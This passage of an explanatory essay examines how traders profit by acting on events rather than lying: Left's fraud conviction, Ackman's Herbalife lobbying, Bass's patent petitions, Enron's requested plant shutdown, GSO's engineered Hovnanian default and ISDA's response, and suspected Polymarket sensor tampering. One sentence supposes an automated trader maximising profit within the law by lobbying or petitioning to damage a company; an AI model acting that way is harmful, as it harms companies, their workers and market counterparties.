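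On 1 June 2026 the jury convicted Andrew Left on 13 counts and acquitted him on four. He faces up to 25 years in prison, according to WTOP News' *Short seller Andrew Left convicted of securities fraud* (2026). He told Semafor that he would appeal (*Short-seller Andrew Left will appeal fraud conviction*).

Left's lawyers have also asked for a new trial. A finance executive at Grand Canyon Education, one of the companies Left had written about, testified that Left's reports contained false statements. In August the company disclosed that authorities were investigating trades in its shares by someone who was not an employee, and it later put the executive on leave. Nobody has publicly accused the executive of wrongdoing. Left's lawyers say the executive was the only prosecution witness who linked Left to actual misstatements rather than omissions, and that the jury should have known about the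 investigation. In November 2026, Law Street Media's *When Wall Street's Watchdogs Become the Suspects* reported that the court would hear the motion on 1 December and sentence Left on 8 December.

If that description of the evidence is right, the case was mainly about whether Left deceived investors about his own intentions, whereas a classic short-and-distort scheme involves lying about the company.

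### What honest short sellers contribute

Left had made his name more than ten years earlier by accusing the drug company Valeant of accounting irregularities, and he eventually turned out to be right. Investigating a company takes months of work that nobody but a short seller may be willing to pay for. Managers have little reason to expose their own fraud, and shareholders lose money when it comes out. A short seller profits from exposing it, and that profit pays for the research.

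In August 2024, the short-selling firm Hindenburg Research published a critical report on the server maker Super Micro. More than two years later, Super Micro acknowledged in a filing that the SEC had subpoenaed it about matters Hindenburg had first raised, according to Law Street Media. The subpoena suggests that Hindenburg's questions were worth asking, though it is not a finding of wrongdoing.

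There is also broader evidence that short selling makes prices more accurate. Mitts cites several studies that found prices reflect information less well when the law restricts short selling, including Beber and Pagano (2013) on the bans governments imposed during the financial crisis. Fox and colleagues (2009) found that short selling on one day predicts bad news on the next. Even in Mitts's sample, more than two-thirds of the average price fall after a pseudonymous article remained on the fifth day, and he accepts that many of these articles probably contained some truth.

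These studies mostly concern short selling in general, which usually involves no publicity, so they don't show that public campaigns do more good than harm. But honest short sellers also have a reason to publish. One fund can rarely sell enough shares to correct an inflated price alone, and holding a short position is expensive and risky because the fund has to pay to borrow the shares and the price can rise without limit. So the fund publishes its research, waits for others to sell and then takes its profit. Honest and dishonest campaigns can therefore leave almost identical trading records. Some short sellers take their case to regulators or courts instead of publishing it.

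### Opinion and deception in US law

The clearest violation is a false statement of fact. A short seller who writes that a company has defaulted on a loan, knowing that it has not, commits securities fraud. *Short and Distort* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Mitts's summary of his research, explains that the law requires both a misstatement and an intent to deceive, so an honest mistake is not enough.

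Writers can avoid this test by wording their claims carefully. SkyTides wrote of "evidence" and "allegations" against Insulet. It may be literally true that somebody had made an allegation, even if the allegation was false. Mitts saw no immediate sign of an actionable misstatement in the article.

Opinions have more protection, though it is not complete. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about the documents companies use to sell new securities, the US Supreme Court held that an opinion can be a misstatement if the speaker does not sincerely hold it. A short seller may say that a share is worth half its price, even if he is wrong, so long as he believes it. Proving what he believed is difficult. Mitts and his colleague John Coffee have proposed treating a sudden reversal in trading as presumptive evidence of insincerity. This seems fair when somebody sells short, publishes an attack and a day or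 two later bets heavily that the price will rise. Merely closing the short position is much weaker evidence, since a person can believe that a share will fall to $10 and still prefer a certain profit at $15.

The Left case was largely about a third kind of deception, which lawyers call scalping, in which the author conceals plans that contradict the published advice. In February 2020 the law was unsettled enough that twelve law professors, including Mitts, asked the SEC to clarify that closing a short position soon after publishing a report can be fraud if the author has not disclosed the intention to do so. A jury has now convicted someone for similar conduct, but the verdict does not bind other courts, and an appeal court may still reject the theory.

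The short seller Muddy Waters used to warn readers that it intended to begin closing "a substantial majority" of its position on publication, and has since added "possibly all", according to Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*. In November 2026 Hunterbrook, a publisher with an affiliated hedge fund, accused the chipmaker AMD of questionable business ties in China and disclosed that the fund was short AMD's shares. Protos reports that AMD denied the claims and that its shares fell 7.7% in a day. Readers who know about the position can discount the report, but the fund gains from the fall whether or not the claims are true.

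## Lobbying and patent challenges by investors who had sold short

A short seller can also bring down a share price without lying or breaking the law. If a regulator restricts a company's business, or a tribunal cancels one of its patents, its shares may fall and stay down, as they would after a factory closure. Anyone may ask a regulator to investigate, and US law lets almost anyone ask the Patent Office to cancel a patent. Two hedge fund managers, Bill Ackman and Kyle Bass, made such requests openly in the 2010s while betting against the companies they targeted. Because lawful requests carry no expected penalty, a short seller only has to weigh the cost of the campaign against the expected gain.

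### Ackman's campaign against Herbalife

Herbalife sells weight-loss shakes and vitamins through independent distributors, who earn money on their own sales and on what their recruits buy. US law allows this arrangement, called multilevel marketing, if the products reach people who want them. If distributors earn money mainly by recruiting, the business is a pyramid scheme, and the people who join late lose money. Parloff (2015), in *The siege of Herbalife*, explains that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, may fine a company for misleading claims and let it keep operating, but must shut down a pyramid scheme, the outcome Ackman was betting on.

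On 19 December 2012 the television channel CNBC reported that Ackman's fund, Pershing Square, had sold Herbalife shares short. The position was worth about $1 billion. The shares fell 10% in six seconds. The next day Ackman gave a three-and-a-half-hour presentation with 342 slides, arguing that Herbalife was a pyramid scheme, and made clear that he expected the shares to become worthless. By 24 December they had dropped from $41.57 to $24.24.

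Anyone who had sold short $1 billion of shares at the starting price had a paper gain of more than $400 million after that fall. Ackman stayed short and began trying to persuade officials to act, whereas the seller in a short-and-distort campaign would have bought back as many shares as he could that week.

Ackman hired lobbyists to warn community groups about Herbalife, and gave the groups money to find victims and put them in touch with regulators. His agents placed advertisements, set up telephone lines and looked for whistleblowers among former employees. They also asked charities, citizens and politicians to write to the FTC and at least seven state attorneys general. According to Parloff, some of the letter writers did not realise that a hedge fund manager was behind the campaign. He also presented his case to the FTC, the SEC and federal prosecutors, and urged Herbalife's auditor not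 to sign its accounts.

*After Big Bet, Hedge Fund Pulls the Levers of Power* (Schmidt, Lipton and Stevenson, New York Times, March 2014) describes Ackman's campaign against Herbalife. At a dinner in a Manhattan steakhouse, Ackman told other hedge fund managers about a letter in which Representative Linda Sánchez called for an inquiry into the company. He had lobbied her personally, and he read to them from a copy of the letter on his phone. Her office announced the letter a month later and backdated the announcement to the day before the dinner, according to the copy of the article on GuruFocus. An investor who lobbies officials may therefore learn their plans before other traders do, and could profit from that knowledge even if the officials achieved nothing.

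By then Ackman had won over four members of Congress and several state and city politicians, according to a passage quoted in Election Law Blog's *Important and extensive NYT report*. An earlier short seller had similarly pressed the Obama administration to investigate for-profit colleges.

Pershing Square spent $264,000 on federal lobbyists in 2013, the first year it hired any. Herbalife spent nearly $2 million on federal lobbying that year, Lincoln Daily News reported. Pershing Square's figure excludes Ackman's research, his advertising and the money he gave to community groups, so the whole campaign cost much more. But a one percent fall in Herbalife's share price would have earned about $10 million on a $1 billion short position, so a fall of 0.03 percent would have covered the lobbyists' fees.

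### Why a partly successful campaign lost money

The FTC opened a formal inquiry into Herbalife in March 2014 and settled with the company in July 2016. Under the settlement, Herbalife paid $200 million to compensate consumers, according to the FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2016). It also had to stop making deceptive promises about income, track sales to real customers and base distributors' rewards on those sales. If too few of its sales were to customers, it had to cut its senior distributors' rewards. The FTC (2016) required it to pay an independent auditor to monitor its compliance for seven years.

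The FTC did not classify Herbalife as a pyramid scheme, but said the company would have to "start operating legitimately", as quoted in Nutritional Outlook's *Herbalife Agrees $200 Million FTC Settlement, Will Restructure Multilevel Marketing Business*. The FTC had thus accepted much of what Ackman said. His role in causing the inquiry is less clear. Parloff attributes it to Ackman's pressure, while the National Consumers League (2016) points out that it had asked the FTC to investigate in March 2013 and describes the inquiry as a response to the League and others.

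The share price rose instead. It was about $92 when Ackman gave up his position in February 2018, according to CNN's *Bill Ackman's Herbalife disaster is finally over* (2018). Someone who had sold short at $41.57 and bought back at $92 would have lost about $50 a share.

A regulator's action can raise a share price if investors had feared something worse. Suppose Herbalife's shares would be worth $80 if the FTC left the company alone and nothing if the FTC closed it. If investors put the chance of closure at 40%, the shares trade at $48. The FTC then settles on terms that reduce the company's profits and make each share worth $65. That is $15 less than if the FTC had taken no action, but the price rises from $48 to $65 because closure is no longer a danger, and the short seller loses $17 a share.

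These numbers are invented, but something similar happened in February 2016. Herbalife disclosed that it was discussing a "potential resolution" with the FTC, and its shares rose about 27% in a day, according to Fortune (2016). Ackman could make the FTC more likely to act, but he could not choose what it did, and he needed its most drastic option.

Ackman's publicity also attracted opponents. Several hedge funds bet on Herbalife, and the investor Carl Icahn became its largest shareholder. Their purchases supported the price, and buying back shares sold short costs more as the price rises. A short seller who sold about 24 million shares for $1 billion at $41.57 each would have needed $2.2 billion to buy them back at $92. In November 2017 Ackman replaced the short sale with put options, which capped his possible loss at 3% of the fund's capital, according to Fortune's *Bill Ackman Is Capping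 His Losses on Herbalife* (2017).

Herbalife's shares fell 32% in one day, to their lowest price in 14 years, six years after Bill Ackman exited his bet against the company. Reinicke and Mulima (2024) report in *Bill Ackman claims delayed victory over Herbalife after stock's 32% plunge* that by then he had only what he called a "psychological short".

Ackman's campaign against Herbalife is an imperfect example of what a trader interested only in money would do. He had promised to give his personal profits to charity, though his investors would have kept theirs. He told Parloff that the return on his time was "quite poor" and that he might not have made the investment had he known, yet he carried on for more than two years afterwards. Parloff wondered whether he was trying to save face. A trader without pride or convictions would probably have given up sooner.

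### Bass's petitions against drug patents

A drug company with a valid patent can keep cheaper copies of its drug off the market, so its share price depends heavily on its patents. In 2011 Congress created inter partes review, a faster way to challenge patents. The Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal within the US Patent and Trademark Office, hears these challenges.

The challenger files a petition arguing that some of a patent's claims, the numbered statements of what it covers, were obvious or not new. When Bass filed his petitions, a panel of three judges opened a review if the challenger had a reasonable likelihood of defeating at least one claim. The panel then cancelled any claim that was more likely than not invalid, whereas a federal court would have required clear and convincing evidence of invalidity. Bass's side estimated that a review cost about $1 million per drug. A court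 case could cost $3 million or more and take several years, according to the Cato Institute's *Drugmakers' Unwelcome Surprise*.

Anyone except a patent's owner may petition the board to cancel it. Multak (2018) notes that people expected makers of generic drugs to be the main petitioners in the drug industry. In January 2015, Bass announced what he called a "short activist strategy". He and Erich Spangenberg, who was known for suing technology companies over patents, set up the Coalition for Affordable Drugs, a group of companies owned by Bass's funds. They planned to find weak drug patents, petition the board to cancel them and bet against the owners' shares.

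The market reacted strongly at first. Acorda Therapeutics, which makes a multiple sclerosis drug, lost nearly 10% of its value, about $150 million, when the coalition filed its first petition, and nearly another 5% when it filed the second. Shire fell 2.5%. Celgene, another target, gave these figures in its *Patent Owner Motion for Sanctions* (2015).

If a challenge costs $1 million, a trader who has sold $10 million of shares short covers that cost when the price falls 10%. If the price falls only 2.5%, he needs to have sold $40 million short, and if it does not move, no position is large enough. An event study republished in *Attack of the Shorting Bass Addendum* found that the early petitions pushed share prices down by more than their usual fluctuations would explain. The later ones had no consistent effect. Celgene's shares rose about 3% on the day of one petition in May 2015.

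In *Hedge Fund Drug Patent Challenges In Doubt After Bass' Test*, Bultman (2017) reports that, according to lawyers, investors had learned how uncertain a petition's outcome was. Many of the drugs also had several patents. Celgene listed 25 for its cancer drug Revlimid, so defeating one or two might not bring a cheaper version any closer. Bass may also have attacked the most vulnerable companies first, in which case the reactions faded partly because later targets were less vulnerable.

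A trader who stayed short until the board decided also risked losing money if it refused the petition. Acorda's shares rose more than 29% in after-hours trading when the board refused Bass's first two petitions against the company in August 2015, according to Business Insider. A trader still short $10 million of the shares would have lost about $2.9 million.

The coalition had a respectable record before the board. Bultman reports that it filed 34 petitions against 28 patents and that the board invalidated at least some claims in nine cases. The board opened a review in about 56% of cases. The coalition's side compared this with 46% for other drug patent petitions of the same period, but the Patent Office's figure for all biotechnology and drug cases since 2012 was 61%. In cases that reached a final decision, the board cancelled 54% of the claims the coalition had challenged, compared with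 39% in the field generally. Managing IP's *PTAB issues last Coalition for Affordable Drugs written decision* counts 33 petitions and reports that the coalition defeated at least some claims in 27% of them, which is also nine.

Bass did not publish his returns. Lawyers inferred that the strategy had failed, since he stopped filing petitions and few others copied him. His funds may have made money anyway. In September 2015 politicians attacked high drug prices after the company Turing sharply raised one drug's price, and biotechnology shares fell to more than 24% below their July peak. Fortune (2015) presumed that Bass had gained from the fall, though his petitions had not caused it. A short seller's profit is therefore poor evidence that the seller influenced anything.

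### The patent board's ruling on profit

In July 2015 Celgene asked the board to dismiss the petitions against its patents as an abuse of process. It argued that Congress had designed the review as a cheaper alternative to litigation, and that Bass was using it to move share prices. It also cited two emails from 2014 that had draft petitions against the same patents attached. One was from Spangenberg and the other was from a group that Celgene believed he was helping. Celgene took the emails as demands for payment in return for not filing. The coalition replied that neither email had demanded anything, and that Celgene had never answered Spangenberg's.

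The board denied the sanctions motion in September. In *Decision Denying Sanctions Motion*, Tierney (2015) wrote for the six judges that profit is "at the heart of nearly every patent" and nearly every review, so an economic motive is not in itself an abuse. Congress had opened the procedure to anyone except the patent's owner, not only to the owner's competitors. The judges took no position on short selling as an investment strategy, except to note that it was legal and regulated.

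Celgene argued that a sound petition becomes an abuse if the petitioner's reasons are bad, and the board rejected that argument. Because Celgene had not claimed that the petitions lacked merit, the board did not have to decide how to treat a short seller who files a hopeless petition because he expects the announcement alone to lower the price.

### Paid scrutiny or a diverted public agenda

Like short sellers who expose fraud, these investors can argue that their profits pay for work nobody else would do. In the Coalition for Affordable Drugs' *Opposition to Patent Owner's Motion for Sanctions* (2015), Bass's lawyers wrote that Revlimid cost more than $200,000 per patient each year, and that nobody before the coalition had challenged any of its listed patents at the Patent Office. Generic drug makers were the natural challengers, but the lawyers cited the FTC's finding that a generic maker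 often does better by settling with the patent owner and sharing the profits of high prices, a deal that a short seller has no reason to make. Ackman said that he had protected people whom Herbalife was deceiving, and the FTC's settlement with Herbalife considerably supports that claim.

Critics object that these investors direct public institutions towards whatever is profitable. The economist Veronique de Rugy blamed the reach of government for giving people a reason to use it to move markets, according to The Daily Signal's *Congressional Democrats Assist Billionaire Hedge-Fund Manager in Wall Street Feud*. An agency that can investigate only a few companies may neglect worse offenders whose shares nobody can sell short. The target also has to defend itself even if the accusation is false. By September 2015 Herbalife had spent almost $90 million on its defence.

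The coalition answered that it could "only succeed by invalidating patents", and so would profit only by doing the public some good. But Acorda's shares fell when Bass filed his petitions, six months before the board refused them both. A short seller who bought the shares back on the day of the first filing would have profited from a challenge that failed.

A challenger may also defeat a bad patent, save patients money and still lose on his short position because the shares rise for some other reason. Private profit and public benefit are only loosely connected, most loosely when the trader closes his position before anyone has judged his claims.

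Much depends on how carefully the institution examines what it receives. The patent board heard both sides and refused review in over 40% of the coalition's cases, so the profit motive affected which patents the board looked at, but no one has shown that it affected which ones the board cancelled. Legislators who write a letter at a lobbyist's request don't test the claims in a comparable way, and the letter may move the share price anyway. The hidden sponsorship in the Herbalife campaign is harder to defend than the bet itself, because officials who receive a letter from a community group cannot allow for a financial interest they don't know about.

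### What a ban on illegal acts leaves open

A human or automated trader instructed to maximize profit within the law could petition the patent board, as Bass did, and lobby regulators, as Ackman did. The trader could not use bombs or false statements, but could still harm a company or use a public body to make a position profitable.

Legislators could restrict some of this activity, but it would be hard to do so without losing its benefits. The drug industry asked Congress to limit who may file petitions, to keep hedge funds out. According to Bultman, the proposals did not advance. They would have excluded sound challenges along with weak ones. Fox Business' *Herbalife climbs after Ackman says Pershing exiting short* reports that Herbalife took part in lobbying for a law aimed at short sellers. Companies can lobby too, and they have their own financial reasons for wanting less scrutiny.

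Patent reviews have become harder to obtain since 2025, for reasons mostly unrelated to short selling. The Patent Office's director now decides whether to open a review, and the share of petitions granted at this stage fell from 68% in the 2024 fiscal year to 42% in part of the 2026 fiscal year, according to Fish & Richardson's *Post-Grant Report*. A proposed rule would also bar reviews of claims that have already survived a challenge elsewhere, or that a court is likely to rule on first. The rule was close to final in August 2026, according to the National Law Review's *USPTO's PTAB Rulemaking Signals a Major Shift in IPR Practice* (2026).

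Petitioners must again name everyone with a real interest in the case before a review can begin, as Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Restores Pre-SharkNinja Requirement for Petitioners to Identify All RPIs* (2025) explains. This rule would not have stopped Bass, whose companies named him and his funds in 2015.

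## Closed plants and an arranged default

Ackman and Bass had to persuade officials who were free to refuse them. A trader who runs the company, or can pay the people who run it, has a much better chance of getting the outcome that would make the position profitable.

Allen and Gale describe an early example. At the start of the twentieth century, the managers of American Steel and Wire, a US maker of wire and nails, sold its shares short and closed its mills. After the share price fell, they bought back the shares and reopened the mills. This is action-based manipulation, because the managers moved the price by an act other than trading.

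The managers decided when the mills would close and reopen, so they knew roughly when the price would fall and when it would recover. They also bore very little of the cost, since most of the lost profit fell on other shareholders and the workers lost their wages. In the break-even condition, c is only what the act costs the trader, so a closure that costs a company $1 million can be worthwhile for a manager who makes $100,000 from it and owns few of the shares.

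The 1934 ban on managers short-selling their own firm's shares does not stop an outside trader from holding a short position and asking the managers for help.

### The recorded request to close a power plant

California and neighbouring states ran short of electricity in 2000 and 2001. Late on 16 January 2001, an employee of the energy trading company Enron, identified only as Bill, called a worker named Rich at a small power plant in Las Vegas. Bill asked the staff to "get a little creative" and "come up with a reason to go down", and told Rich not to take notes. Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *New evidence* reports that the plant was to go off line the next day, when rolling blackouts hit an estimated one million customers in California. A federal order at the time required generators to send their power to California.

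The call survives because energy traders routinely taped their calls to keep a record of oral contracts. A publicly owned utility in Snohomish County, Washington, obtained 2,800 hours of Enron's tapes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a Small Utility Exposed Enron Traders*. The utility had its own reason to publicise them, since Enron was suing it for $122 million over a power contract, according to a news report quoted in This Modern World's *Remember Enron?*.

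The recording is strong evidence that someone at Enron wanted the plant closed and a pretext for closing it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tapes Reveal Enron's Power Plant Rigging*, utility officials said Enron did this to profit from higher prices. That is an inference, but a reasonable one, since three Enron traders had pleaded guilty to fraud charges over manipulation of the California market. It doesn't show how much Enron earned from this closure.

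We would need to know Enron's position to work out whether it profited from a plant closure. Suppose power sells for $300 a megawatt-hour and the plant's fuel costs $100. Closing a 50-megawatt plant for a day gives up 1,200 megawatt-hours, or $240,000 of profit. If the closure raises the market price by $5, a company that bears this loss must sell another 48,000 megawatt-hours at the higher price to break even, which is the daily output of 40 such plants. A company that had promised to deliver power it did not yet own would lose money from the same closure.

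*CFO* magazine reports that the shutdown reduced supply and raised prices, which is plausible in a shortage. However, a plant of this size supplies perhaps a few tens of thousands of homes, so its closure can explain only a small part of the blackouts. The utility's $1.1 billion estimate, reported in The Seattle Times' *Enron gouged $1.1 billion, utility says* (2004), covers all of Enron's alleged schemes.

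### Insurance on somebody else's debt

A later case is much better documented, because the parties put the arrangement in writing and a court examined it. It involved credit default swaps, a form of insurance on a borrower's debt. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller pays out if the borrower defaults. The buyer doesn't need to have lent the borrower anything, so a swap can also be a bet that the borrower will default.

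Each swap covers a stated sum. After a default, an auction sets a price for the borrower's cheapest bond, and the seller pays the difference between that price and the bond's face value. A swap covering $10 million pays $6 million if the bond is priced at 40 cents on the dollar, but only $300,000 if it is priced at 97 cents.

A committee of ten dealers and five investment firms decides whether a default has occurred. In early 2018 the standard contract for North American companies counted any failure to pay $1 million or more after a grace period as a default, whatever the reason. The people who wrote and traded these contracts assumed that companies would avoid default if they could, because defaulting damages a company's reputation and makes borrowing harder. A swap holder who had lent the company nothing might want a default, but would normally have no way to cause one.

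### GSO's offer to Hovnanian

Hovnanian, a large US homebuilder, had two sets of bonds due in 2019. It held plenty of cash, but its agreements with other lenders prevented it from using the cash to repay most of the bonds, so it had to borrow again. It looked for lenders in early 2017 with little success.

GSO Capital Partners, the credit arm of the investment firm Blackstone, offered to help. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2018), a GSO manager, Ryan Mollett, had begun planning in February 2017 for GSO to buy swaps on a company, then lend to it cheaply in return for a small default. He took the idea from iHeart Communications, which had deliberately defaulted on some of its debt two months earlier.

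Hovnanian announced the deal on 28 December 2017. Solus Alternative Asset Management's *Complaint*, filed by a hedge fund that had sold swaps on Hovnanian, sets out the terms:

1. GSO would lend Hovnanian at least $132.5 million at 5% to repay the first set of bonds. Indexes of bonds from similarly risky companies were yielding about 11%.
2. Holders of the second set, which paid 8%, could exchange them for cash and two new bonds, one paying 13.5% until 2026 and the other 5% until 2040.
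3. A Hovnanian subsidiary would buy $26 million of the old 8% bonds.
4. Hovnanian would promise not to pay its subsidiary the interest on them.

The interest due on 1 May 2018 was half a year's worth, or $26 million × 8% ÷ 2 = $1.04 million. This was just enough to trigger the swaps and far too little to allow Hovnanian's other lenders to demand early repayment. Hovnanian would default only on interest it owed to itself and would pay everyone else on time.

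But the missed payment alone would have earned GSO little, because Hovnanian's existing bonds traded close to face value. According to Bloomberg's *Goldman Is Said to Slash Its Position in Controversial CDS Trade*, GSO had swaps covering $333 million. With the cheapest bond at 97 cents on the dollar, those swaps would have paid about $10 million. The deal therefore included the 5% bond, which few investors would want because it paid a low rate for 22 years. It traded at about 40 cents, which implied a payout of about $200 million. K&L Gates' *By Indirections Find Directions Out* (2018) notes that investors had caused defaults to collect on swaps before, and that the new feature appeared to be a bond designed to trade at a low price.

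GSO paid for this by lending $132.5 million at six percentage points below the market rate, a discount worth about $8 million a year. It had also paid for its swaps and would receive some of the unattractive new bonds, so its profit would have been well below $200 million. That still left enough to share with Hovnanian, and the sellers of the swaps would pay for all of it.

Solus said that GSO started buying swaps in late 2016 because it expected Hovnanian to fail, and arranged the default only when the company's finances improved and the bet turned bad. The court found that GSO had bought a substantial position in anticipation of the deal. In Solus's account, GSO was trying to rescue a losing bet, whereas the court's finding implies that it bought swaps because it planned to arrange a default. GSO may have done both, buying some swaps before it had the idea and some after. A trader with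 such a plan would have found the swaps cheap in mid-2017, because investors had become more confident that Hovnanian would pay its debts.

### Two sides bidding for one decision

Solus had sold swaps covering $260.5 million, so at 60 cents on the dollar it stood to pay out about $156 million. Goldman Sachs had also sold swaps on Hovnanian. Other swap buyers stood to collect a windfall without having contributed to the deal.

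Solus also tried to influence the outcome by offering Hovnanian financing at below the market rate, with a clause that would have put the company in default on Solus's loan if any missed payment triggered the swaps. Hovnanian was not a party to any swap and was free to choose the offer that best served its shareholders. It chose GSO's, which included long-term lending at lower rates.

The two funds were in effect bidding over whether Hovnanian would pay $1.04 million to its own subsidiary. A fund can afford to bid up to the amount it expects to gain or save on its swaps, and on these figures GSO had more at stake than Solus. So whether the swaps paid out depended less on Hovnanian's finances than on which fund held the larger position and could use it to offer a better loan.

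A trader can use the same method to prevent a default. According to Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Solus Settle Fight Over Hovnanian CDS Trade* (2018), the hedge fund Chatham lent to the newspaper chain McClatchy in a way that market participants believed would benefit people betting that McClatchy's parent company would keep paying its debts.

### The lawsuit and the settlement

Solus sued GSO and Hovnanian on 11 January 2018, alleging market manipulation and misleading disclosures, and asked the court to block the deal. Judge Laura Taylor Swain refused on 29 January because Solus could lose only money, which damages could repay if it won the case. She did not decide whether the deal was manipulation, but she remarked that the industry could change its own contracts if it disliked engineered defaults.

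On 24 April, staff in three divisions of the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, issued a *Statement on Manufactured Credit Events*. They warned that such events "may constitute market manipulation" and said the divisions would consider all available actions. They did not name Hovnanian or find that anyone had broken the law.

Hovnanian skipped the payment on 1 May, which began a 30-day grace period. Rumours had circulated since the deal was announced that swap sellers would try to reduce the payout. The head of Solus suggested on television that he might bid up the price of the new bond in the auction, which would reduce the payment on each swap. Bloomberg Opinion's *Goldman and Blackstone Are Friends Again* doubted that this would work, because the sellers would have to buy the bonds at inflated prices from GSO. Goldman exited most of its position during May, largely through trades with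 GSO.

On 30 May GSO and Solus settled. Hovnanian made the missed payment just before the grace period ended, so the swaps did not pay out, and Solus dropped its lawsuit. Hovnanian paid nothing towards the settlement and kept its cheap financing.

Hovnanian was therefore the clearest winner. Solus avoided the payout. It said in its complaint that the rise in swap prices had already cost it more than $60 million on paper, but it would have recovered much of that when the threat of default disappeared. Goldman probably lost money by leaving early. GSO presumably profited from the swaps it closed out with Goldman, but its remaining swaps would have lost most of their value, and it still had to lend to Hovnanian at 5%, so it is unclear whether GSO gained overall.

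### The case for GSO

Matt Levine, a financial columnist and former investment banker, defended the deal in Bloomberg View's *When Cleverness Becomes Manipulation*. He argued that GSO had manipulated a company but not a market. It had offered Hovnanian a good loan on unusual conditions, and Hovnanian had accepted. GSO had not placed misleading orders or traded one asset to move the price of another. Under the swap contract, a missed payment of a certain size triggered a payout, and Hovnanian was going to miss such a payment.

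Under the CFTC's traditional test, manipulation requires that the accused could influence prices, intended to create a price that does not reflect legitimate supply and demand, and caused an artificial price. GSO could clearly influence the price of the swaps. Levine questioned whether that price was artificial. If the right price for a swap reflects how likely it is to pay out, a high price was correct, because everyone knew Hovnanian planned to default. The price was artificial only if it is supposed to measure the company's ability to pay.

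Sellers also had some warning. IFR's *Investors cry foul over Blackstone's CDS fraud* reports that GSO had made similar deals involving Codere and Norske Skog, though both companies were in some financial distress. The parties were professional investors who could have demanded different terms, not small shareholders like those Andrew Left was accused of misleading. The deal may also have done some good by moving money from a bet between funds into loans for a homebuilder.

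This is a good argument that GSO did not cheat on the contract as written, but a less convincing one that the market should tolerate such deals. Solus compared them to letting homeowners burn down their own houses and collect on the insurance, which would make the insurance very hard to price. A lender seeking protection against Hovnanian running out of money would have to pay a premium that also covered the risk of another fund paying Hovnanian to default. Levine himself had written that after this deal a swap seemed to pay $100 "if the company wants it to".

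The argument also depends on what the parties disclosed. Solus accused Hovnanian of telling its bondholders about a possible default without explaining that GSO held swaps and would profit from it. If that was true, the disclosure could have been misleading even if the bargain was lawful. The case settled, so no court ruled on either question.

### What the 2019 rule change closed

The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the trade body that publishes the standard contract, proposed a new test in March 2019 and issued the final version that summer. A missed payment now counts as a default only if it results from or causes a deterioration in the borrower's creditworthiness or financial condition.

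The proposal, ISDA (2019), also lists signs that a missed payment should not count. The Hovnanian deal matches them closely:

| Sign that the payment should not count | Hovnanian in 2018 |
|---|---|
| The borrower agreed to miss it, and an essential purpose was to benefit a swap holder | GSO made the default a condition of its loan |
| The borrower also agreed to issue debt likely to be the cheapest in the auction | The 5% bond due in 2040 |
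| The borrower had enough money to pay | Hovnanian could easily have paid |
| Only affiliates or other friendly lenders went unpaid | Its own subsidiary |
| Other lenders did not gain the right to early repayment | The sum was too small |

No single sign is decisive, but a committee applying this test would be very unlikely to accept a default arranged like Hovnanian's.

The new test can also deter a trader who thinks a deal might pass it. Suppose a deal would pay a swap holder $200 million but requires $50 million of cheap lending that the holder can't take back. Under the old rule, the payout would have been almost certain and the deal very profitable. If the holder now thinks there is only a 20% chance that the committee will accept the default, the expected payout is $40 million and the deal loses money on average. ISDA also said that uncertainty about the ruling weakens the incentive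 to arrange a default.

A second change to the contract can reduce the face value that counts for settling swaps if the borrower issued the bond for less than 95% of its face value, according to Mondaq's *Decision Time for the ISDA 2019 Narrowly Tailored Credit Events Protocol*. This makes it harder for a company to create a $60 payout by issuing a $100 bond for $40. The change would be harder to apply to a bond like Hovnanian's, because Hovnanian issued it in exchange for old debt as part of a package, and people could disagree about its issue price.

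The changes took effect on 27 January 2020. By then, more than 1,300 firms and funds had agreed to apply them to their existing swaps, according to Clifford Chance's *Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Amendments Implemented at Last* (2020). The changes do not apply to swaps on government debt, and they do not automatically apply to older contracts whose parties did not sign up.

### What it left open

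The main change covers only missed payments. It does not stop a trader from paying a company to avoid a default, as Chatham allegedly did, or from arranging for a company's debt to move to another part of its group. Moving the debt may make swaps on the original company nearly worthless, because that company has no debt left to default on. *Opportunistic Credit Default Swap Strategies* (Carruzzo, Zide and King, 2018) calls these "orphan" swaps. Their sellers gain because they keep collecting premiums and are unlikely ever to have to pay out.

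A harmful default is also more likely than a harmless one to meet the wording of the test. Hovnanian's missed payment would have failed partly because it did the company so little damage. If a trader instead paid a company to miss a payment large enough to let its other lenders demand their money back, the default would worsen the company's finances and could meet the literal test. The committee could still reject it because it was arranged. The trader would also have to pay much more, since the company would want compensation for the damage, but a trader with a large enough position might be able to afford it.

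ISDA deliberately allows some arranged defaults. Lenders who have bought swaps may refuse to help rescue a struggling company, because a rescue without a default would make their swaps worthless. The company can therefore agree to miss a payment so that those lenders collect on their swaps and support the rescue. ISDA's guidance generally allows this if the company would otherwise probably go bankrupt. That seems sensible, but the committee then has to judge whether the company is really in danger and why the parties made their agreement.

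Robert Pickel, a former head of ISDA who testified for Solus, had told the court that the market needed a clear rule and that banning engineered defaults would require an inquiry into the borrower's intent. The new test doesn't directly require that inquiry, but several of the signs in the guidance depend on intent. Under the proposed guidance, the committee doesn't have to investigate. If it has no information to the contrary, it may presume that a missed payment passes the test. Hovnanian had announced its plan in public filings four months before it skipped the payment, but if a company in real difficulty made a private agreement with a swap holder, the committee might never learn of it.

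## Prediction-market bettors who interfered with the event

GSO had to lend Hovnanian $132.5 million on generous terms to arrange a default. Changing the outcome of a prediction-market contract can cost far less, because some contracts depend on a single person, instrument or web page. In April 2026 France's national weather service, Météo-France, suspected that someone had tampered with its equipment at Charles de Gaulle Airport, near Paris. Readings from the airport decided bets on Polymarket.

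### The sensor at Charles de Gaulle

Polymarket let traders bet for or against a particular figure, such as 18°C, being the day's highest temperature in Paris. According to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, these contracts settled on readings from the airport's weather station, so the outcome depended on one sensor, regardless of temperatures elsewhere in the city.

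The temperature readings spiked on two evenings. On 6 April the temperature averaged 18°C all afternoon, jumped to 22°C at around 7 pm, and then fell back (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026, *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*). On 15 April it peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and fell to 16.9°C, then climbed to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Each spike was the highest temperature of its day.

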